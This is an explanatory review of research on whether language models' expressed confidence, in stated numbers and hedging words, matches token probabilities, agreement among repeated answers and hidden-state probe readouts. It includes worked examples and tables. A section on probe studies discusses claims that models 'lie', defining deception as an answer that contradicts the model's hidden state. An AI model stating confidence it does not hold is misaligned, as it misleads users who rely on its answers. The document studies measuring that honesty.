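Kim and Kang tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from TriviaQA (1,000), SciQ (1,000), TruthfulQA (817) and four subjects of the MMLU exam set (1,155). SciQ and MMLU are normally multiple choice, but here the models had to answer in their own words. Pairing each model with each question set gave 20 settings and 19,604 usable answers in total.

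Each model first answered every question under a prompt from Tian and colleagues that asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. Suppose a model replies to the 1904 Olympics question with "Guess: St. Louis" and "Probability: 0.9". Kim and Kang keep the answer, the stated confidence of 0.9 and the label "correct". They then put the same answer after three different texts and read its token probability each time:

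- **Bare prompt.** The user's message is "Question: Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics? Answer:" and the model's reply begins directly with "St. Louis".
- **"Answer:" prompt.** The user's message contains only the question, and the model's reply begins with "Answer: St. Louis".
- **Confidence prompt.** The user's message is the full request for a guess and a probability, and the model's reply begins with "Guess: St. Louis". This is the prompt that produced the answer.

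At this stage, the software feeds the model the whole text and records the probability of each token in the answer, without having the model write anything new. Any difference between the three readings must come from the text around the answer, because the answer stays the same.

| Text before the answer | Mean token probability | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
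| Bare prompt | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| "Answer:" prompt | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| Confidence prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

The mean token probability was almost five times as high in the confidence prompt as in the bare prompt. The AUROC of token probability rose from little better than guessing to above that of stated confidence. The AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702 because the stated numbers were the same. Token probability ranked answers better in the confidence prompt than in the bare prompt in all 20 settings.

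The signal with the lower expected calibration error (ECE) changed between these two prompts in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only those where 95% confidence intervals supported a winner under both. On SciQ, for example, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence had the lower ECE after the bare prompt, but its token probability did after the confidence prompt. Stated confidence was above the models' accuracy after both prompts. For the same answers, token probability was mostly below accuracy after the bare prompt and above it after the confidence prompt.

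The result held in four larger models, including Qwen2.5-72B, where the change was at least as large. It was weaker in base models, which have had no chat training. Their token probability ranked answers better in the confidence prompt in only 9 of 20 settings.

### Why rescaling cannot repair the difference

The rise in AUROC from 0.568 with the bare prompt to 0.757 with the confidence prompt shows that the bare prompt does more than lower every probability by a similar proportion. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a formula that gives higher outputs for higher inputs cannot change it. Suppose a right answer has a probability of 0.10 and a wrong one 0.20 after the bare prompt, and that the values are 0.90 and 0.60 after the confidence prompt. Any such formula applied to the bare-prompt values would still rank the wrong answer higher.

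Kim and Kang also fitted rescaling curves and measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. With a separate curve for each prompt, the score was 0.196 for the bare prompt and 0.170 for the confidence prompt. Applying one prompt's curve to the other prompt's readings made the score worse in every setting, by an average of 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other. This brings both scores to about 0.32, which is worse than reporting 0.5 for every answer.

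### The verdict on "about 70%"

Suppose one of these models tells a user that it is about 70% sure of its answer (an expressed confidence of 0.70). That is 0.55 above the mean token probability after the bare prompt, so the statement counts as overclaiming, but only 0.03 below the mean after the confidence prompt, so there it counts as honest.

These averages don't show whether "about 70%" is honest for any particular answer. It is honest only if that answer's own probability lies between 0.55 and 0.85. A mean of 0.732 could come from answers that are all in that range, or from 73% of answers with a probability near 1 and the rest near 0, in which case none are. The bare prompt's mean of 0.149 is more informative. Because probabilities cannot be negative, at most 27% of answers can reach 0.55, so "about 70%" would overclaim on at least 73% of them.

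The models actually stated higher numbers, averaging 0.913 for their right answers and 0.813 for their wrong ones. Under the confidence prompt, the mean token probabilities were 0.833 and 0.658. The stated averages were therefore higher by 0.08 for right answers and by about 0.16 for wrong ones, and the second gap is just past the tolerance. Under the bare prompt, typical gaps would be far larger for both right and wrong answers.

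### Which part of the prompt matters

The bare prompt and the confidence prompt differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang changed one part at a time. They combined four versions of the user's message with two openings for the model's reply, "Answer:" and "Guess:". One version adds only an instruction to reply with a short best guess and nothing else. Another is the confidence prompt without its request for a probability.

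| User's message | Mean probability, "Answer:" | Mean probability, "Guess:" | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Short-answer instruction | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt, no probability request | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.612 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the improvement comes from the instruction to give only a short answer, which raises AUROC by 0.173 when the reply opens with "Answer:". Asking for a probability hardly changes the ranking when the reply opens with "Guess:", but it raises the mean from 0.663 to 0.732. The size of each effect depends on the order of the edits, so Kim and Kang don't credit the whole change to one part of the prompt.

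A plausible explanation is that chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence. Suppose a model starts its reply with "The" 80% of the time and with "St." only 15% of the time. If "Louis" is nearly certain after "St.", the product for "St. Louis" is about 0.15, even if every sentence beginning with "The" goes on to name St. Louis. The product reflects both the model's confidence in the city and its preference for short replies. That preference may vary between questions, which would make the product worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

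The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. When Kim and Kang showed the options and asked for only a letter, switching prompts changed the ECE comparison by 0.057 or less in four of the five models. Qwen3.5-9B was the exception, with changes of 0.148 on MMLU and 0.343 on SciQ.

### Answers generated in the scoring prompt

An answer also tends to get a higher probability in the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang had each model answer the questions again, using only the short-answer instruction. The new answer differed from the original on about 60% of questions. In the bare prompt, which had produced neither answer, the mean probabilities were almost the same (0.149 for the original answers and 0.157 for the new ones). In the confidence prompt, which had produced the original answers, those answers averaged 0.732 and the new ones 0.545.

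This is partly because the models chose their answers by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, so the chosen answer has an advantage in the prompt where it was chosen. For "about 70%", the gap would be −0.03 with the original answers' mean and +0.155 with the new answers' mean, and the second gap is just large enough to count as overclaiming. A cutoff set on a model's own answers will therefore be too strict for answers from elsewhere.

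### Stated confidence in a supplied answer

Stated confidence was constant in the main experiment because Kim and Kang elicited it only once. To see what affects it, they wrote an answer after "Guess:" themselves and let the model fill in the probability, without telling it who had written the answer.

Confidence in a correct answer clearly depended on its wording. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models were on average 0.114 more confident in the main form than in the first alternative. Where the two forms differed, the gap was 0.152, about the size of the whole tolerance. The main form matched the models' own right answers in 77% of cases and the alternative in 18%, so the models may be more confident in the form they would have written.

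Whether the answer was right made less difference. A correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of pairs it got less. With the alternative form on TriviaQA, the wrong answers got 0.019 more confidence than the correct ones. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. Absurd answers, taken from unrelated questions, got low confidence, averaging 0.183.

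Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed a model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how confident it was. On MMLU, stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher across six open models when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it was 11 points.

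An 18-point difference in stated confidence can change whether a statement counts as honest. Suppose a model states 0.90 confidence in an answer shown as its own and 0.72 in the same answer shown as the user's. "It is X" expresses full confidence, so it exceeds the first number by 0.10 and the second by 0.28. It counts as honest if we use the first number and as overclaiming if we use the second. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as the user's because this improves calibration, but better calibration alone doesn't mean that the lower number is the model's real confidence.

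### Is the prompt that produced the answer the natural choice?

One reply is that researchers should read token probability in the prompt that produced the answer. Kim and Kang recommend this for a system that scores its own answers to decide whether to give them, and their results support it. Token probability had a higher AUROC for the original answers when it was read in their own prompt. For answers written under the short-answer instruction, the AUROC was 0.775 in their own prompt, 0.730 in the confidence prompt and 0.573 in the bare prompt.

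The rule also excludes the strangest reading, a mean of 0.149 for short answers that the models had written under a different prompt but that were scored after a bare question. Kim and Kang acknowledge that their design scores a fixed answer under prompts that did not all produce it. A model asked a bare question might well reply with a sentence, and a researcher would then have to decide which of the sentence's tokens count as the answer.

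The rule still doesn't give a single number, because several prompts can produce the same answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, asked 11 models questions using ten differently worded instructions. All ten asked for a short answer and none for confidence. For answers that meant the same thing, token probability was fairly stable on average, with a standard deviation across prompts of about 0.05 or 0.06.

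Individual answers could vary more. All ten prompts led a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer that oxidation occurs at the anode, with token probabilities from 0.72 to 1.00. A stated confidence of "about 70%" is honest at 0.72 but 0.30 too low at 1.00. The rule accepts all ten readings because every prompt produced the answer. Prompts can also differ by more than these small changes of wording. In Kim and Kang's tests, prompts that didn't ask for confidence had mean probabilities from 0.149 to 0.663.

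The prompt that produced the answer can also contain the model's own mistakes, because any working the model writes before answering becomes part of that prompt. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, notes that an answer can be highly likely after a wrong line of reasoning. A high token probability may then show only that the answer follows from the working.

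The rule is a reasonable default for judging honesty because it measures the model in the situation where the model made the statement. The verdict may therefore not hold for the same statement made under another prompt.

### What to report

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for studies that compare stated confidence with token probability. The table lists each item with its evidence. "Difference" means the gap between the two signals' ECEs unless the table names AUROC.

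| What to report | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|
| Prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer | In the confidence prompt, answers it had produced scored 0.187 higher than answers from another prompt |
| Which answer the probability and the correctness label refer to | Using the reference answer instead of the model's own lowered the mean in the confidence prompt from 0.732 to 0.273 |
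| Full prompt for reading the probability, including the chat format and where the answer starts | Changing from the bare prompt to the confidence prompt moved the difference by 0.287 |
| Method of combining token probabilities | Changing it moved the difference by 0.054 in the bare prompt |
| Rule for judging correctness, and the answer format | Requiring an exact match moved the difference by 0.181 in the bare prompt and 0.005 in the confidence prompt |
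| A ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE | Requiring an exact match in the bare prompt moved the AUROC difference by only 0.033 |
| Method of estimating ECE, including its confidence groups | Changing the method moved the difference by 0.027 or less |
| Confidence intervals for the difference | The signal with the better AUROC changed in 13 settings by the raw figures, but intervals supported only 8 |
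| Source and exact wording of any supplied answer | Another correct wording changed stated confidence by 0.114 on TriviaQA |

The tests cover short English answers from open models, judged by matching text, so these effects may differ in size for closed models or longer answers. A study that labels statements as honest would also need to report the number it assigns to each hedge and the tolerance it allows.

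## Hedging words against agreement among repeated answers

Token probability can fall just because a model prefers to answer in a full sentence, as happened after the bare prompt. Sampling agreement avoids that problem because it compares the meanings of repeated answers rather than their wording, but it depends on how researchers sample the answers and what they count as agreement.

### Counting the answers that agree

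A second language model usually judges whether each repeated answer agrees with the original, and its judgments are fairly reliable. Yona and colleagues labeled 100 examples by hand, and the resulting agreement scores correlated at 0.97 with the judge's. Liu and Cohan found that their judge matched human labels on 98% of 300 examples.

Answers that neither match nor contradict the original are harder to score. Suppose a model answers the 1904 Olympics question ten more times, saying "St. Louis" seven times, "Chicago" once and "I don't know" twice. In Yona and colleagues' formula, only a contradiction lowers the score, so agreement is 0.90. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) ask the judge whether each new answer is consistent with the original and give half a point if neither yes nor no applies, so agreement is 0.80. Counting only answers that name the same city gives 0.70.

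| Treatment of "I don't know" | Agreement | "It is X" (1.00) | "It is probably X" (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as agreeing | 0.90 | +0.10, honest | −0.20, underclaiming |
| Counts as half | 0.80 | +0.20, overclaiming | −0.10, honest |
| Counts as disagreeing | 0.70 | +0.30, overclaiming | 0.00, honest |

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, describes the whole set of answers instead of one answer's share. The researcher puts answers with the same meaning into one group and estimates the probability p(c) of each group c, here by its share of the samples. Then:

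semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

For the ten answers above, with "I don't know" as its own group, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. Leaving out the two non-answers lowers it to 0.38, so this measure also depends on how the answers are grouped.

Semantic entropy cannot be compared directly with a hedge, because it is calculated for a question rather than for a single answer. If six of ten sampled answers are St. Louis and four are Chicago, the entropy is 0.67 whichever city the model gave the user. Agreement is 0.60 for St. Louis and 0.40 for Chicago.

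### Temperature

Sampling temperature, T, controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. The software divides the output scores by T before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. Suppose one token decides the answer, and at T = 1 the model gives answer X a probability of 0.80 and the only alternative 0.20.

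| Temperature | Expected agreement with X | "It is X" (1.00) | "It is probably X" (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | +0.06, honest | −0.24, underclaiming |
| 1 | 0.80 | +0.20, overclaiming | −0.10, honest |
| 2 | 0.67 | +0.33, overclaiming | +0.03, honest |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the same answer and agreement reaches 1.00. A temperature of 1 is the natural choice because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues and Liu and Cohan both used it, except that Liu and Cohan ran the Qwen3 models on their developer's recommended settings. Both teams list the effect of temperature as future work.

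Liu and colleagues also report that they generated their 20 comparison answers by beam search, which keeps the most probable texts at each step instead of sampling at random. Beam search normally returns 20 different texts. If a model gives "St. Louis" a probability of 0.90 and spreads the rest over many rivals, the list might in an extreme case contain "St. Louis" once and 19 other cities, giving an agreement of 0.05. Their agreement scores may therefore not estimate how likely the model is to repeat its answer.

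### The 2024 test of hedges

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models (Nano, Pro and Ultra), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 932 questions each from Natural Questions and PopQA, a set of questions about people and works that are often obscure. Each model answered under four prompts. One asked for a one-sentence answer, one for a less specific answer if the model was unsure, and one for a precise hedge if it was unsure. The fourth added four worked examples to the request for hedges.

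Yona and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by agreement and averaged the faithfulness scores with equal weight on each group. They named the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). If a model never hedges, its faithfulness on each answer equals its agreement, so a plain average would give a higher score to a model that gives the same answer more consistently, even if it chose its words no better. A model that never hedges scores about 0.50 on cMFG.

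With the plain prompt, none of the five models hedged, even though each model's average agreement among repeated answers on PopQA was at most about 0.8. The table shows cMFG for the two strongest models.

| Prompt | Gemini Ultra, PopQA | GPT-4, PopQA | Gemini Ultra, Natural Questions | GPT-4, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Less specific if unsure | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
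| Hedge if unsure | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Hedge if unsure, with examples | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Even the best score, 0.70, is weaker than it looks, because some uninformative strategies score above 0.50. Suppose a model put "probably" (0.70) before every answer, and its agreement values were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average gap would be (0.7² + 0.3²) ÷ 2 = 0.29, giving a cMFG of 0.71. Always saying "the chances are about even" (0.50) would score 0.75. A model can therefore raise its cMFG by hedging more often, even if it doesn't hedge the right answers. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and agreement, even in two of their best combinations of model and prompt.

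Asking for hedges could also change the answer. In one example, a model given the plain prompt named Harold Pinter as the screenwriter of *The Dress*. When asked to hedge, it said the writer was "probably Alex van Warmerdam". The model's repeated answers may agree with the new answer more or less often than with the old one, so a researcher has to measure agreement again.

### MetaFaith

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets that cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense, with 1,000 questions from each. When the prompts didn't ask for hedges, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of their simple prompts for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. No prompt was consistently best.

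Liu and colleagues' remedy, MetaFaith, uses a strong language model to write system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. In the most effective version, these prompts describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and list hedges with the probabilities people attach to them. They also tried the list without the description. The table gives average cMFG on PopQA, with a range where prompts written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave different results.

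| Model | Simple request to hedge | List of hedges | List and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The list of hedges accounts for at least half of the gain for all four models. Across all datasets, MetaFaith raised a model's average by up to 0.24 over the simple request and mostly preserved accuracy. Three graduate students who work on language models compared 120 pairs of response sets and preferred MetaFaith's in 83% of them. This is good evidence that readers prefer the new answers, but weaker evidence that the hedges follow agreement, since always expressing 50% confidence would match GPT-4o-mini's score of 0.75.

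Liu and colleagues also replaced sampling agreement with other confidence signals. On PopQA, when the prompt did not ask for hedges, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score was 0.50 with sampling agreement, 0.53 with token probability and 0.31 with one stated probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.59, 0.21 and 0.37. The models' hedging was the same under every signal, but replacing sampling agreement with token probability cut Llama's score by more than half.

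Some of these differences may come from how the scores were calculated. The published formula for token probability is one minus the probability of the answer, which would give a likely answer low confidence. Another signal, the average of 20 stated probabilities, scored 0.02 to 0.10. A model that answers without hedging could score that low only if its stated confidence were close to zero, or if the scoring penalized a signal whose values fall into few of the ten groups.

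Liu and colleagues left these signals out of their main experiments because the signals matched the wording poorly. That is a questionable reason, since the experiments were meant to test whether wording matches confidence. Choosing the signal that best fits the wording may make the models look more faithful than they are.

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

Liu and Cohan give each hedge a value, the average agreement of the sentences in which a model uses that hedge. These values show whether a model hedges consistently, even if its hedges don't mean what they mean to people. To collect hedges, they told the models to hedge when unsure, using at most one hedge per sentence. They kept hedges that a model used at least ten times and treated the absence of a hedge as its own category.

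Like GPT-5, other models lost accuracy on a new dataset. When Liu and Cohan applied the same values to another dataset, the average error exceeded the 0.15 tolerance for nine of the 13 models.

Answers that Qwen3-32B, an open model, hedged with "likely" had an average agreement of 0.63 on PopQA and 0.96 on SciQ, the science exam set. On SciQ, the model wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, with an agreement of 1.00. That sentence underclaims by 0.30 if "likely" takes the human value of 0.70, and by 0.37 if it takes the model's PopQA value. It counts as honest under the model's SciQ value, with a gap of −0.04. Hedge values tended to be higher on datasets where a model was more accurate, with correlations above 0.6 for seven models. A reader would therefore need to know how hard a question is for the model before interpreting "likely".

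Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash distinguished hedged from unhedged answers fairly consistently across datasets, but they did not order the hedges themselves consistently. With unhedged answers included as a category, the rank correlation of hedge values between datasets was 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without that category, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception and still had a correlation of 0.78.

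Liu and Cohan also gave four models a prompt modeled on MetaFaith's description of self-awareness. The prompt was meant to make hedges, as people read them, match agreement among repeated answers, but it made the confidence behind different hedges more similar. The spread of each model's hedge values, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, shrank in all four models, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B.

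### An unhedged answer and a hedged one

Suppose a model states flatly that Harold Pinter wrote *The Dress*, but only four of ten new answers name him, while six name other people. Agreement is 0.40, so the sentence overclaims by 0.60. Ten samples are enough to judge it dishonest by this measure, because if the true agreement rate were 0.85, the lowest at which a flat sentence counts as honest, four or fewer matches would occur only about 0.1% of the time. If the model reports 90% confidence when asked, the same sentence is honest when measured against stated confidence, with a gap of +0.10.

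GPT-5 answered a PopQA question with "It was likely Brent", and Liu and Cohan measured an agreement of 1.00 over 20 new answers. If "likely" means 0.70, the value people give it, the sentence underclaims by 0.30. If it means 0.81, the average agreement when GPT-5 uses the word on PopQA, the sentence underclaims by 0.19. If GPT-5 had given its confidence as 50%, the sentence would overclaim by 0.20 when measured against that figure, using the human value for "likely".

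| Statement | Sampling agreement | Verdict | Stated confidence (invented) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The screenwriter was Harold Pinter" | 0.40 (invented) | +0.60, overclaiming | 0.90 | +0.10, honest |
| "It was likely Brent" | 1.00 | −0.30, underclaiming | 0.50 | +0.20, overclaiming |

Hedging words and agreement among repeated answers can indicate different levels of confidence without contradiction. A model can give varied answers and still state high confidence in whichever one it has written. It can also repeat a best guess in which it has low confidence, as in Wagner and Abend's objection.

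### Repeated misconceptions

A model that has learned a popular falsehood can repeat it as consistently as it repeats a fact. Suppose someone asks how much of the brain people use, and all ten answers are the common myth, "10%". Agreement is 1.00, so "People use 10% of their brains" is honest under this signal, while "People probably use 10% of their brains" underclaims by 0.30. Agreement shows that the model would give the next user the same answer, but not that the answer is likely to be true.

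This also limits what a model could learn from agreement about when to hedge. Suppose 100 answers all have an agreement of 1.00, but only 90 are right and the other ten repeat misconceptions. Judged by agreement, unhedged wording is honest for all 100, and a rule based on agreement cannot pick out the ten. That would take a signal that is different for those ten. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that gpt-3.5-turbo's sampling agreement was far worse calibrated on TruthfulQA, which is built around misconceptions, than on ordinary trivia, which suggests that the problem is real.

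### Questions with several acceptable answers

A model can also give different answers without being unsure of any of them. Asked ten times to name a city that has hosted the Summer Olympics, it might say Paris three times, London three times, Tokyo twice and Athens twice. All four answers are right, but the semantic entropy is 1.37, which would normally suggest considerable doubt.

Agreement here depends on how the software turns short answers into statements. If it turns "Paris" into "Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics", none of the other answers contradicts it and agreement is 1.00. Liu and colleagues' instructions include examples that put "The answer is" before a bare reply. "The answer is Paris" conflicts with "The answer is London", so a judge could put agreement at 0.30. The unhedged answer "Paris" would then count as overclaiming by 0.70 instead of as honest, although the model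 has learned that Paris hosted the Games.

Yona and colleagues avoided most ambiguous questions by keeping only those with a single correct answer, though they caution that their filter for PopQA was imperfect. They also suggest that a model answering an ambiguous question state which meaning it is using. Asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, for example, it can specify the global premiere and give that date. If half the samples give the premiere date and half give the date of the later American release, agreement is 0.50, so a model that said it was 50% sure of the premiere date would count as honest under this signal. But readers would wrongly conclude that the model doubted the date, when only the question was unclear. A researcher can separate the two causes of disagreement by naming the event in the question and sampling again. The answers should then agree if the question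 was ambiguous, and keep varying if the model does not know the date.

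## Stated confidence against probes of hidden states

Sampling agreement misses any error that a model repeats every time. A probe readout might catch some of those errors, because it is computed from the model's hidden states rather than its answers. In several recent comparisons, probes predicted whether answers were right better than the model's stated confidence did. Researchers disagree about whether a probe measures the model's own confidence, and therefore about whether a statement more confident than the readout is unfaithful or only badly calibrated.

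### How researchers train a probe

A linear probe, the weighted sum described earlier, is trained on several thousand answers, each usually labeled 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the probe's output. The penalty is therefore largest when the probe is confident and wrong.

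Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and came from a right answer (label 1). With the weights and the constant at 0, the weighted sum is 0 and p is 0.50, for a penalty of 0.69. A simple training method changes each weight by the step size × (label − p) × the matching hidden number, and the constant by the step size × (label − p). With a step size of 0.4, the weights become 0.4 and −0.2, and the constant becomes 0.2. The sum for the same hidden state is now 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2, so p rises to 0.77 and the penalty falls to 0.26. Over many answers, training gives the largest weights to the numbers that best separate right answers from wrong ones, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

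Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model whose hidden state has 5,120 numbers at each layer. A probe of that size, trained on about 10,000 answers, can fit chance patterns in the data, so they penalized large weights and tested the probe on new questions. They compared seven positions in the text and all 40 layers, and chose to read the hidden state at layer 24, at the last token before the answer, when the model has finished its reasoning.

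The labels usually come from a person or a second model comparing each answer with an answer key. Some researchers label a question with the share of repeated attempts that were right.

### Why early disagreements did not show lying

By 2023, several studies had found that probes could pick out true statements more accurately than a model's own output probabilities, and some researchers had concluded that language models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the two methods on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early open models without chat training. The output method, which they called a query, used the probability the model gave each possible answer. Their probe estimated the chance that an answer was right from the final layer's hidden state for the question paired with that answer. They then rescaled the probe's estimates so that they added up to 1 for each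 question.

They distinguished three kinds of disagreement. Suppose someone asks whether a whale is a fish, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. If the probe gives "yes" 0.50, the model has answered confidently although its hidden state shows no clear preference, which they called confabulation. If the probe gives "yes" 0.05, the hidden state strongly favors "no", which they called deception. In the third kind, heterogeneity, queries do better on some groups of questions and probes on others.

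Only deception looks like lying, and it was notable on just one of the question sets, CREAK, which consists of true and false claims about everyday things. In many cases the probes did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they gave more confident, correct answers. Combining the two methods raised accuracy further where they were strong on different questions, which would be odd if the probe simply detected the truth and the output hid it.

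The probes also had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on many labeled examples, while the queries used none. When Liu, Casper and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on true question-and-answer pairs, its queries became more accurate than the probe by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK. The probe remained more accurate by 1.7% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

The verdicts used here don't separate confabulation from deception. "Yes, a whale is a fish" overclaims by 0.50 if the probe reads 0.50, and by 0.95 if it reads 0.05. Both count as overclaiming, but in the first case the model has only left out its doubt.

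### Two directions in the hidden state

A probe's weights also define a direction, the one in which moving the hidden state raises the readout fastest. Miao and Ungar (2026) used such directions in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* to test whether accuracy and stated confidence depend on the same internal signal.

One probe was trained to predict accuracy, measured as the share of 50 attempts that were right, using prompts that never mentioned confidence. Another was trained to predict stated confidence, using prompts that asked the model to rate its chance of solving a problem, from 0 to 100, without solving it. Both probes read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On new questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in its labels, and the confidence probe up to 85%.

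The two sets of weights pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

Stated confidence can still track accuracy from one question to the next when the probe directions for the two are at right angles. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the accuracy probe reads only the first while the confidence probe reads only the second. The directions are at right angles, but if the two numbers are perfectly correlated across questions, the readouts will be too. Miao and Ungar checked for this kind of overlap. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. The strongest correlation between the two groups of directions was between 0.23 and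 0.36 at most layers and never exceeded 0.40. The two signals are therefore mostly separate.

For their other main result, they calculated the directions differently. They took the average hidden state for questions with high stated confidence and subtracted the average for questions with low stated confidence, then did the same for high and low accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine between the two directions rose from about 0 in the early layers to +0.26 at layer 21. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

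The figures +0.26 and −0.63 are cosines, equal to angles of 75 and 129 degrees, not correlations between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The negative value means that the change in the hidden state that goes with higher stated confidence partly resembles the change that goes with lower accuracy. The two figures come from different layers, so they don't measure a drop at any single point in the model.

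Miao and Ungar call the reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that effort on a hard problem inflates the model's confidence. Their design doesn't test this directly, because the joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution and they read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The plotted cosines come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar report that the near-right angle also holds in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but they leave larger models as an open question.

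They also showed that the confidence direction affects the confidence a model states. They added a multiple of this direction to the hidden state while the model rated itself on math problems. Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 23.1% with a multiple of −0.75, 64.7% without the change, and 99.0% with +0.75. If the accuracy probe read 0.60 for a problem, the first rating would underclaim by 0.37, the second would be honest with a gap of +0.05, and the third would overclaim by 0.39. The probe's reading would stay the same because it comes from a separate run.

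### York at 85%

Xi and colleagues give an answer from Qwen3-14B that shows how a stated number and a verbal hedge can be judged differently for honesty. The question was which city became the UK's first European City of Culture in 1990. The correct answer is Glasgow, but in its reasoning the model wrote "I think" it was York, added that it was "not 100% sure", and put its confidence at "around 85%". Its final line was "York, 85", while the probe's score was 0.665.

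The table compares the number and the hedge with the probe readout and with the model's stated confidence. It scores the hedge "I think it's" as 0.63, the human value in Duan and colleagues' pooled table.

| Statement | Expressed confidence | Against the probe (0.665) | Against stated confidence (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "around 85%" | 0.85 | +0.185, overclaiming | 0.00, honest |
| "I think" it was York | 0.63 | −0.035, honest | −0.22, underclaiming |

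The verdict on the hedge is fairly robust. Even if "not 100% sure" lowers the expressed confidence to 0.55, the gap to the probe is −0.115 and the wording still counts as honest. The stated number overstates confidence at a tolerance of 0.15 but counts as honest at 0.20. The hedge appeared in the reasoning, while the final line gave only the city and the number, so a user who reads just that line sees the less faithful expression of confidence.

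The probe reading is also uncertain. Xi and colleagues compared single probe readings with how often Qwen3-14B got the same question right in a separate set of samples. The root-mean-square error was 0.229, larger than the 0.185 gap between the stated 85% and the probe reading. The York question also came from TriviaQA's training questions, which supplied the probe's training data, so the probe may have been trained on another answer to it.

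York was one of five answers that Xi and colleagues picked to check how they replaced stated numbers with probe readings. They chose the five from the 493 answers, out of 14,951, whose gap was between 18 and 22 points. The other four were right.

| Answer | Correct? | Stated | Probe | Gap | Tolerance 0.15 | Tolerance 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times Square | Yes | 0.95 | 0.727 | +0.223 | Overclaiming | Overclaiming |
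| United States of America | Yes | 0.95 | 0.742 | +0.208 | Overclaiming | Overclaiming |
| Chris Huhne | Yes | 0.95 | 0.749 | +0.201 | Overclaiming | Overclaiming |
| York | No | 0.85 | 0.665 | +0.185 | Overclaiming | Honest |
| Elizabeth | Yes | 0.99 | 0.806 | +0.184 | Overclaiming | Honest |

At the wider tolerance, the only wrong answer counts as honest and three of the right ones still overclaim, because faithfulness does not depend on whether an answer is correct.

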